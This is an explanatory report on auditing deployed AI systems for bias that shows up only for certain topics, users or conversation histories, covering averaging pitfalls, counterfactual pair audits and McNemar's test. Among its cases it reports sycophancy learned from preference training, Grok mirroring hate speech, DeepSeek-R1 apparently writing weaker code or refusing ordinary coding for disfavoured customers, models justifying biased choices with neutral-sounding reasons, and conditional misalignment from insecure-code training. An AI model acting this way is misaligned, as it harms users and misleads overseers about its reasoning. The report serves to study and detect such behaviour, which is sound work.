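# Detecting bias in deployed AI systems that appears only for some queries, some users or long conversations

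## What is conditional bias, and why do averages miss it?

Conditional bias is a systematic difference in treatment that appears only under certain conditions, such as a particular topic, kind of user or conversation history. A chatbot may answer two groups equally well on almost every request, but give one group worse answers when a request contains a certain word or the chat has run for fifty messages. Fairness tests usually report the difference between groups averaged over many requests, which can be close to zero even when the bias is large for the people it affects.

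### Models, products and answers that vary

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes two broad stages in building a model. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, developers refine its behaviour, for instance by showing it worked examples, or by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising others.

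The choice of each token is usually random, and a setting called the temperature (T) controls how random. If z_i is the score of token i, the chance of picking it is

P(i) = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At 0, it should pick that token every time, and the same prompt should always yield the same answer.

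In practice, a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because of server load. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size changes the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers. This produces tiny differences that can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that successive requests may also run on different chips. So if two people get different answers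 to the same question, that alone is not evidence of bias.

Most people use AI through a chat product, an app or website that combines a model with a system prompt, memory, search and other tools. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. The system prompt is a set of instructions from the company running the service, which the model receives before the user's message. Programmers can instead query a model through the developer interface (API), normally without that prompt or memory. This difference matters for testing. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a page where the company publishes instructions for its Claude apps, notes that updates to them do not apply to the Claude API and that some chats run on versions the company does not publish.

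Memory is information from earlier conversations that a product stores and gives the model later. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, and since April 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post announcing a newer version. Memory can also draw on custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The 2026 post compares answers with and without memory to a request for help with a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the model listed the standard sights, but with memory it built the trip around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning.

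### Different and unfair are separate questions

The two Singapore answers differ systematically, but few people would call that unfair. The word "bias" can refer to either the difference or the injustice. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies, separates "desired bias", which a system needs to meet its objectives, from "unwanted bias". In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) use the word only descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions caused by the presence or absence of some attribute. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 played a loan officer. Changing only a sentence about the applicant's religion raised the approval rate for members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. That is a bias in the descriptive sense, whatever one thinks of its direction.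 Arcuschin and colleagues leave the question of whether a given factor is inappropriate to a later review.

Treating every difference as a fault leads to mistakes. Under US law, only men can be conscripted, and a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A model that answers "no difference" to questions about such cases is wrong. Yet *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that groups should be treated the same. A model that can't recognize group differences could get a perfect score on such benchmarks. Measurement can establish that a difference exists and how large it is, but calling it unfair takes a further argument about what the task requires.

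It also matters whom the bias affects. Older research on algorithmic fairness mostly concerned people whom a system judges, such as loan applicants or defendants. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, calls this third-person fairness and contrasts it with first-person fairness, which is fairness to the user in the conversation. The study focuses on users because people probably use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. One chat can involve both kinds of fairness. If Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, a weak draft may come from bias against Lakisha as the user or against Emily as the subject of the letter, and a test that varies only one of the names would miss bias against the other person.

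### What can bring a bias out

The condition may be something in the user's request, such as the topic, the task or a single word. For example, the security company CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive terms. The condition may also be who the user seems to be. A model has no direct knowledge of its user, but it can pick up cues from a name, a dialect, a stated opinion or a line in memory. Or the condition may be what came before, either earlier in the same chat or in weeks of stored conversation. Auditors use the term "trigger" for the word, topic, task or user cue that brings out a bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

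These conditions overlap and combine. Memory, for instance, contains both a history of past conversations and a good deal of evidence about who the user is. A bias might also appear only when two conditions are met at once, such as when a user who has expressed distrust of doctors asks a medical question. Twenty topics, ten kinds of user and five conversation lengths make 1,000 combinations, and nobody knows in advance which topics to include.

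### Conditional and average disparity

Let Y be the outcome an auditor cares about, for example 1 if an answer mentions a legal right and 0 if it does not. Y(a) is the outcome when the prompt carries cue a, and Y(b) is the outcome when it carries cue b and is otherwise identical. Two such prompts form a counterfactual pair. The disparity under condition c is then

D(c) = E[Y(a) − Y(b) | c]

where E is the average over all queries that meet the condition, and over the random variation in the model's answers. If the conditions do not overlap and together cover every query, the average disparity is

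D = Σ P(c) D(c)

where P(c) is the share of queries that fall under condition c.

An invented case shows what the weights do. Suppose an assistant answers questions about housing, and 1% of the questions concern eviction notices. When a tenant writes in standard English, the answer to an eviction question mentions the right to appeal 80% of the time. When the tenant writes the same thing in a regional dialect, it does so 60% of the time. On all other questions dialect makes no difference. The average disparity is

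0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.2 percentage points

A gap of 0.2 points can affect thousands of answers a day, though most readers of an audit would dismiss it. If the service handles ten million questions a day, 100,000 of them are about eviction. If half of those are in dialect, about 10,000 answers a day leave out a right that would have been mentioned had the same question been asked in standard English. OpenAI's study of user names found a real case of this dilution. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in under 0.1% of answer pairs on random prompts, but in over 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories.

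Now suppose instead that a careers assistant gets equal numbers of questions about engineering and nursing. It encourages men to apply 15 points more often than women when the job is in engineering, and 15 points less often when the job is in nursing:

0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × (−15) = 0

Cancellation is harder for an auditor to detect than dilution. With a large enough sample, the auditor will be able to distinguish a diluted gap of 0.2 points from zero. When opposite gaps cancel, the true average is exactly zero, so collecting more data only makes the auditor more confident that nothing is wrong. The auditor can see the problem only by splitting the data by topic.

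The weights P(c) describe the traffic, so the average disparity can change even when the model doesn't. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, explicitly define their overall rating as an expectation over prompts drawn from a fixed distribution. If the housing assistant were moved to a legal-aid site where half of the questions are about eviction, its average disparity would jump from 0.2 points to 10. A low average on one mix of queries is therefore weak evidence of a low average on another. The formula also assumes that both groups send the same mix, but real groups ask about different things and write in different styles. Swapping one cue in a fixed set of prompts misses any disparity that these differences cause.

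### Cancellation and dilution in published tests

Wu, Semenova and colleagues found both effects while studying compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run (*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, 2026). They measured how far compression shifted three small open models towards or away from stereotyped answers. On a benchmark of gender and occupations, one method moved Llama 3.1 8B about 6 points towards stereotype on items about men and about 4 points away from it on items about women, so the overall change was near zero. Another method produced corresponding shifts of about +7 and −9 points. With a third method, the overall change was −2.2 points, but the change for the occupation "secretary" was −53.1 points.

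These are changes from the uncompressed model, not gaps between two users, but the averaging works the same way. The 95% confidence interval for "secretary" is wide, from −77.7 to −14.1, and an occupation singled out as the worst of many tends to look worse than it is. The opposing gender shifts may also be partly due to chance. In the "secretary" test, the interval for the overall change ran from −9.1 to +4.2, and the intervals for the men's and women's items separately would be wider. It is clearer that a small overall change with an interval that wide does not show that a compressed model behaves as it did before.

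*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares the traits a model assigns to the writers of paired tweets, one in standard American English and one in African American English. Because differences in opposite directions cancel in a mean, the paper also averages the sizes of the differences, ignoring their signs. The careers assistant would score 15 on this measure instead of 0. Random variation no longer cancels either, so even a model with no bias would score above zero.

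*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of the explanations that models write for students in India and the United States, reports both the average deviation and the largest gap between student profiles. A low average with a high maximum suggests that a small cluster of profiles bears most of the harm. Comparing each pair before averaging can also help. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped gender in 1,724 biographies and found that one model, Qwen3-8B, flipped its answers at a rate that did not differ significantly from a paraphrase baseline (p = 0.093). Measures that compared the model's full probability distributions pair by pair still detected the effect. None of these statistics can detect bias under a condition that is missing from the test set, so the housing assistant would pass all of them if no prompt mentioned eviction.

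### Why users cannot see it, and what an auditor can do

The tenant who writes in dialect receives one answer. What it says is fluent and probably accurate, but it leaves out the right to appeal and gives no sign that anything is missing. To notice the omission, the tenant would need Y(a), the answer to the same question in standard English, which the product never shows. Comparing answers with a neighbour helps only a little, because the two could differ by chance or because of something in the product's memory of one person. The tenant can't rely on the product's own explanations either, since OpenAI warns that the list of sources shown beneath a personalised answer may not include every factor that shaped it. Eloundou and colleagues write that name-based differences could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate "even if they are undetected by any single user".

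Job applicants were in the same position long before chatbots. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, so detecting the bias required an experiment. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan submitted fictitious applications for thousands of jobs and reported in 2004 that those under white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those under distinctly Black-sounding names.

A black-box audit applies that idea to an AI system. The auditor sees only inputs and outputs, without white-box access to the model's weights and internal activity. But unlike a tenant, the auditor can hold a request fixed, change one cue, and send both versions as often as the budget allows. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues generated two versions of each loan application, recorded a yes or no for each, and subtracted one approval rate from the other. The difference is an estimate of D(c) for loan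 applications.

The method is cleanest with a single message. Nobody can replay a whole conversation with only the user's name changed, because a different first answer might have led the user to write something else next.

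## Why would a model be biased only for certain words, tasks or users?

A counterfactual pair can show that a cue changes a model's answer, but not why. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. Post-training may suppress open prejudice but leave associations that indirect cues still activate. Training on human preferences may reward a model for agreeing with whoever is asking. Training on a sensitive topic may also affect unrelated tasks. Or the company running the service may have given the model instructions about a particular topic. More than one explanation can apply to the same product, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

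### Associations that post-training leaves in place

Pre-training text is full of stereotypes, and a model that learns to predict the text learns them too. In post-training, developers teach the model not to repeat them, mostly with examples of open prejudice against a named group. A prompt that hints at a group without naming it is unlike those examples, so post-training may have little effect on the answer.

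A model may treat some users differently because their dialect hints at their race. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models with tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers placed each tweet in a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with words like "intelligent" or "lazy". No prompt mentioned race. The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with writers of African American English were all unfavourable, but when the question named African Americans, the adjectives they associated most strongly were all favourable. In invented murder trials where the only evidence was a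 short text by the defendant, the models chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for texts in African American English and 22.8% for texts in standard English.

To see what post-training contributed, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. They rated the models' adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). For direct questions about African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For text in dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes. The gap did widen between these two models, but only because the overt stereotypes improved. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that human feedback was the cause, and both models are now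 several generations old.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar split across more kinds of stereotype. On a standard benchmark of questions that don't give enough information to answer them, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. But when asked to write "black" or "white" next to each word in a list, it gave one response that put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones. Across eight models, this kind of test showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

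Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Ben and Julia, and then chose who should lead a workshop on management and who should lead one on weddings. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models refused to answer about 20% of these decision questions but none of the word lists, as we would expect if safety training teaches models to refuse requests that look discriminatory. But the design magnifies small preferences. A model that rates Ben and Julia almost equally must still give each of them one workshop, so a slight preference can lead to the same assignment every time.

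The best test of the cause is to compare one model before and after post-training. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B, whose two public versions share the same pre-training. They asked the model directly whether it agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, and in separate prompts they asked it to pair the words itself.

| Version of Llama 3 70B | Agrees with the stereotype when asked directly | Pairs "black" with the negative word |
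|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 49.6% | 64.1% |
| After post-training | 8.1% | 91.4% |
| Unbiased answer | 0% | 50% |

Post-training therefore moved the direct and indirect answers in opposite directions. The indirect answers may not be about people, however. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the 91.4% fell to 38.5%, which is below chance. Sun and colleagues argue that the model reads the bare words as colours, so its safeguards against racism do not activate. In support, they report that altering the internal activity of a smaller Llama model so that it processed the words as racial terms reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may not be a racial judgement, and the experiment is consistent with that explanation as well as theirs.

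Some newer models show less bias on the word test when they reason before answering. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) applied the test to 15 of the stereotypes, with scores from −1 to 1 and 0 meaning no bias. Switching on reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, while GPT-4.1, which does not reason by default, scored 0.41. Reasoning hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. An audit with reasoning switched off could therefore find a bias that users would rarely meet in the same model with reasoning on.

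### Hiring bias that appears with realistic detail

In hiring, a longer and more realistic prompt can bring out a bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with a simple test from earlier research, in which the model saw a résumé and an instruction not to discriminate, then decided whether to interview the candidate. Changing the candidate's race or gender made almost no difference. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Although the prompt still included the instruction not to discriminate, gaps in interview rates of up to 12% appeared in models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

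Karvonen and Marks also found bias when they removed the names and added a line about membership of a college alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, indicated Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory indicated White ones. However, a college can indicate prestige and region as well as race.

Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the reverse of what we would expect from stereotypes left over from pre-training. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models with paired résumés in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found the same direction in most of the newer models. Only the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training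 first overcorrected and later improved. That is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after post-training, so they can't rule out changes in the pre-training data as the cause. If they are right, post-training can create a conditional bias as well as hide one.

Karvonen and Marks have good evidence that the hiring decisions depended on the model's internal representation of race and gender. They measured the average difference in internal activity between prompts about Black and White people, and between prompts about men and women. While the model read a résumé, they shifted its activity along each of these directions to the midpoint between the two groups. This usually reduced the gaps to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. Sun and colleagues did the opposite, reducing bias in their word test by making a model represent race where it had not. The word-test bias arises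 when a model overlooks race, and the hiring bias arises when it detects race and acts on it. The two results are therefore compatible, but a developer who fixed one bias could make the other worse.

### Rewards for agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear. It can develop without any developer wanting it, through the way models learn from human preferences. In a common version of the method, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

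P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose a user states an opinion and asks what the model thinks. Answer A agrees with the user, answer B disagrees, and they are otherwise equally good. If raters pick A 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty gives

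new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing with the user grow by a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that originally agreed half the time would now agree 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this point, and other things the raters care about, such as accuracy, reduce the effect. Still, the calculation shows how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model.

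The model shows this habit only when the user gives it an opinion to agree with. If the user asks the same question without revealing an opinion, neither answer is more agreeable, and in this example the model remains equally likely to give either one. Two users with opposite opinions can get opposite answers, which cancel out when an auditor averages them. The effect should be strongest where raters cannot easily check an answer or where no answer is correct, as with political opinions or feedback on a user's poem.

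The arithmetic matters only if people reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed a large set of human preference data from Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. They also found sycophancy in a model before reinforcement learning began, so rewards are not its only source. A model could learn some of it from ordinary text, where people who talk to each other often share opinions.

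In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI could see its own training process, so its diagnosis deserves some weight. But it had changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings alone contributed.

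### Sensitive topics and insecure code

The claim that training on a sensitive topic can affect unrelated work rests largely on a study of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether irrelevant details about a customer changed the security of the code the model wrote. CrowdStrike ran the open model directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app or developer interface.

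The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and most versions added a kind of customer, a political or geographical detail, or both. One version was for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. Running each task five times in each of the 121 configurations produced 30,250 answers per model. A model judge scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also scored, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

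CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system "based in Tibet". This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. The company also reports significantly less secure code for prompts that mentioned Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. When the code was for Falun Gong, the model refused to write any in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied. It often planned the code in detail in its reasoning and then refused.

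The refusals are hard to explain as chance. The Tibet figure is weaker evidence, partly because the baseline prompt mentioned neither Tibet nor a control system, and secure code may be harder to write for control systems. The right comparison would be a control system with no location, or one in the United States. CrowdStrike's list of modifiers includes both, but its report gives no separate results for them. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results.

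The number of comparisons is another problem. Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 answers per configuration, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, 19% is about 48. If the answers are independent, a difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. About two of 120 comparisons with the baseline would then show an increase of that size even if none of the details mattered. A pooled result for all prompts that mentioned Tibet would be far more convincing. CrowdStrike also sells security products, which gives it a commercial interest in alarming findings about AI-written code. This is a reason to want the full results and an independent replication, though it doesn't make the study wrong.

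One attempt at replication failed. gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches, carried out with a colleague in a research training programme:

- They repeated the original design with two of the triggers and a control, on 20 tasks with five runs each.
- They changed the judge's task to a yes-or-no question about a specific flaw.
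- They tested whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general.
- They ran 282 prompts from a security benchmark that uses automatic code analysis instead of a model judge.

None produced a noticeable difference. The model began refusing tasks only when the prompt called the customer a Falun Gong terrorist group.

This leaves CrowdStrike's reported effect on code in doubt but does not refute it. The first approach had only 100 answers per condition, too few to detect an eight-point rise reliably. The judge also rated about 85% of the baseline answers vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to increase that share. gersonkroiz notes that the original report omits details a replication might need, and that neither researcher had a background in security.

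Even if the effect is real, its cause is unconfirmed. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to assess the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's positions taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that these associations made its work worse. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others too.

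There is good evidence that DeepSeek-R1 treats Chinese politics differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared its answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China with those of other, mostly Western models. DeepSeek-R1 deviated from them in all ten categories, but not on 100 questions about US politics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the censorship carried over to smaller models trained on R1's answers, which suggests that it comes at least partly from R1's training and not just from a filter. However, a version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not deviate on the Chinese questions, so how a provider sets up the model seems to matter too.

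Newer DeepSeek models are still selective about such topics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, included 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those involving the critical claims. V4 Pro's compliance dropped by 55 percentage points. These refusals to write about politics are not evidence about the security of code written for a politically sensitive customer.

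Experiments on other models show that spillover is possible. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations behaved well in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers when a system prompt mentioned coding. This happened more often when the mixture contained more insecure code, and DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the same pattern as OpenAI's models. CrowdStrike's conjecture about DeepSeek is similar, but it requires political training to lead to insecure code, whereas in these experiments insecure code led to bad answers in conversation.

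Chinese politics also doesn't easily explain earlier results from CrowdStrike. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, DeepSeek's code for the militant group Islamic State had nearly twice as many flaws as it otherwise would have. Few developers in any country would train a model to regard Islamic State favourably. Perhaps the model does worse work for any customer it associates with wrongdoing, and Chinese political training only adds more customers to that group.

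Ordinary details about a user seem to matter much less. Eren and Barron (2026), in *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, analysed 30.73 million programs that models wrote for users of different genders, countries and occupations. Occupation slightly changed the form of the code, but no group was consistently worse off. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic differences in security between user personas in either model it tested.

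### Instructions from the operator

The simplest explanation for a topic-specific bias is that someone instructed the model to behave that way. Every conversation in a chat product may have the same system prompt, but a line in that prompt can apply to only one kind of question. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) quotes an instruction for xAI's chatbot, Grok, that applies to political questions demanding a partisan answer. It permits Grok to ignore the user's restrictions and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint", but it would have no visible effect on a request for a recipe.

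Two incidents in 2025 exposed such instructions. In May, Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI said that on May 14 somebody, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. It said the change broke its internal policies and promised to publish Grok's system prompts.

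In July, the same account praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and said the underlying language model was not at fault. It identified the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and testing the results. They included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. As a result, xAI said, Grok reinforced views users had already expressed, including hate speech in the same thread. A written instruction had produced a form of sycophancy, and the worst answers depended on what other people had posted first.

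xAI's July test is stronger evidence of a cause than anything available for the DeepSeek code, because it changed the instructions while the model stayed the same. But outsiders have only the company's description of it, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming an unauthorised employee or some old code.

### Why the output does not reveal intent

All four causes can produce the same answer. If a chatbot gives poor advice whenever a prompt mentions a trade union, its operator may have told it to, its raters may have disliked unions, or its pre-training text may have associated them with trouble. In Bayesian terms, an auditor's opinion about intent should change by the ratio

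P(observed answers | deliberate) / P(observed answers | accidental)

If a deliberate instruction and an accident of training are equally likely to produce the observed answers, those answers aren't evidence that the bias was intended. Collecting more of them makes an auditor more confident that the bias exists, but it doesn't help determine whether someone intended it.

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects, as though someone had told it to. xAI said the model's reasoning was that an AI has no opinions and that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. That November, Grok repeatedly posted that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren attributes this to imposing an ideology on a model, while Musk blamed users for manipulating it with adversarial prompts,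 and the posts are consistent with either explanation.

An auditor also can't determine the cause of a bias simply by reading the model's reasoning. Karvonen and Marks found that models justified biased hiring decisions with neutral-sounding explanations. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured bias separately in the reasoning and the answers of five models, and the correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. Even a frank explanation may be incomplete. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and mentioned that helping might be against policies. This identifies the trigger, but not whether a developer intended the model to refuse ordinary programming work.

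Harm doesn't depend on intent either. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the DeepSeek findings as a realised harm while calling the exact intent speculative. A security hole in a company's software is equally dangerous whether it came from a policy or an accident. But the remedy depends on the cause. An operator can delete a bad instruction in minutes, whereas a bias in the model's weights may require retraining. To identify the cause, an investigator needs to change one component at a time, for example by running the same weights without the system prompt or comparing versions from before and after post-training. The investigator also needs the developer's records of who changed what, and why, to establish intent.

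## How do auditors tell bias from random variation?

Before asking what caused a difference between two answers, an auditor has to show that the difference would recur, which a single pair of answers can't do. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a random digit, each time in a new conversation, and it chose 7 about 70% of the time. At that rate, two users who made the same request would get different digits 42% to 50% of the time, depending on how the model spreads its other choices, even if it had no information about either user. To account for this kind of variation, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare a set of repeated answers from before a change to the prompt with a set from after it.

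### Building the pairs

The auditor first chooses a cue, such as the user's name, and an outcome, such as whether the model approves a loan. The auditor then turns a set of realistic prompts into counterfactual pairs that differ only in the cue, keeping the model, system prompt and settings the same. Each version goes into a new conversation so that the model never sees the other version. Sending the two versions close together and in random order helps, because the company may update the model during the test.

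The auditor then repeats the requests. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses a pitch for a language-learning start-up and varies the founder's gender, origin and education. This gives 216 founder profiles, each sent 25 times, or 5,400 requests for every run of a model. The repeats show how much the answer to each profile varies by chance, but not whether other names would have produced the same result. The study has only three names for each combination of gender and origin. An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a group needs more names as well as more requests.

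### Why the direction of a flip matters

The noise floor is how much a model's answers differ when an auditor sends exactly the same prompt again. For a yes-or-no outcome, if the model answers yes with probability p, two independent answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% for a borderline case (p = 0.5) and about 2% when the model answers yes 99% of the time.

Now let p be the chance of a yes with one cue and q the chance with the other. The two answers in a pair differ with probability

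p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

A rise in the flip rate, the share of paired answers that differ, is a poor way to detect a modest bias. In the housing example, the assistant mentioned the right to appeal 80% of the time in standard English and 60% of the time in dialect, a disparity of 20 points. The answers to the two versions would differ in 44% of pairs. But two answers to the same prompt would also differ 32% of the time in standard English and 48% of the time in dialect, an average of 40%. The flip rate is therefore only 4 points higher than random variation alone would produce. In general, this excess is (p − q)², where p and q are the rates at which the assistant mentions the information in each version.

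Counting flips separately in each direction works better. The right is mentioned in 80% of standard English answers and 60% of dialect answers. Only the standard English answer mentions it in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of pairs, and only the dialect answer does in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%. The 20-point difference equals the disparity between the two rates. If dialect had no effect, random variation would produce equal numbers of flips in each direction on average, so the expected difference would be zero.

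### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, tells an auditor whether an imbalance between the two directions is too large to be chance. Suppose an auditor sends a model 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that mention different religions. These counts are invented:

| | Approved in version B | Rejected in version B |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved in version A** | 1,020 | 224 |
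| **Rejected in version A** | 131 | 1,125 |

The model approved 224 applications only in version A and 131 only in version B. The gap in approval rates is therefore 93/2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. If religion made no difference, each of the 355 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. We would expect 177.5 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √355/2, or about 9.4. The observed 224 is 4.9 standard deviations above that. With b and c as the two counts, the same calculation is

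z = (b − c)/√(b + c) = 93/√355 ≈ 4.9

Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large less than once in a million tests.

The formula leaves out the other 2,145 pairs, in which the model approved both versions of an application or rejected both, because those decisions favour neither religion. These pairs do affect the size of the gap. If the same 355 flips had come from 25,000 pairs, z would still be 4.9, but the gap would be only 0.37 points.

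Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. Most of the variation in approvals comes from some applicants being stronger than others, and pairing removes that variation. If the auditor compared the two approval rates as though they came from unrelated applications, z would be only about 2.6.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. If the 2,500 pairs came from 100 applications sent 25 times each, a few unusual applications could produce most of the flips, and z would overstate the evidence. The auditor should then average the repeats for each application and treat each average as one observation.

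### Comparing the cue with a paraphrase

Any change to a prompt may change the answer, even one with no social meaning. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested eight models on 40 statements. Two answers to an identical prompt disagreed 4.17% of the time, and answers to two equivalent wordings disagreed 7.00% of the time. A related comparison of three identical calls with three wordings found 4.25 percentage points more variation across the wordings. The 95% confidence interval for this difference was 0.97 to 7.47 when the analysis treated every combination of model and statement separately, and −0.53 to 8.97 when it kept each model's answers together. The second interval includes zero, so eight models are too few to be sure that the effect would appear in others.

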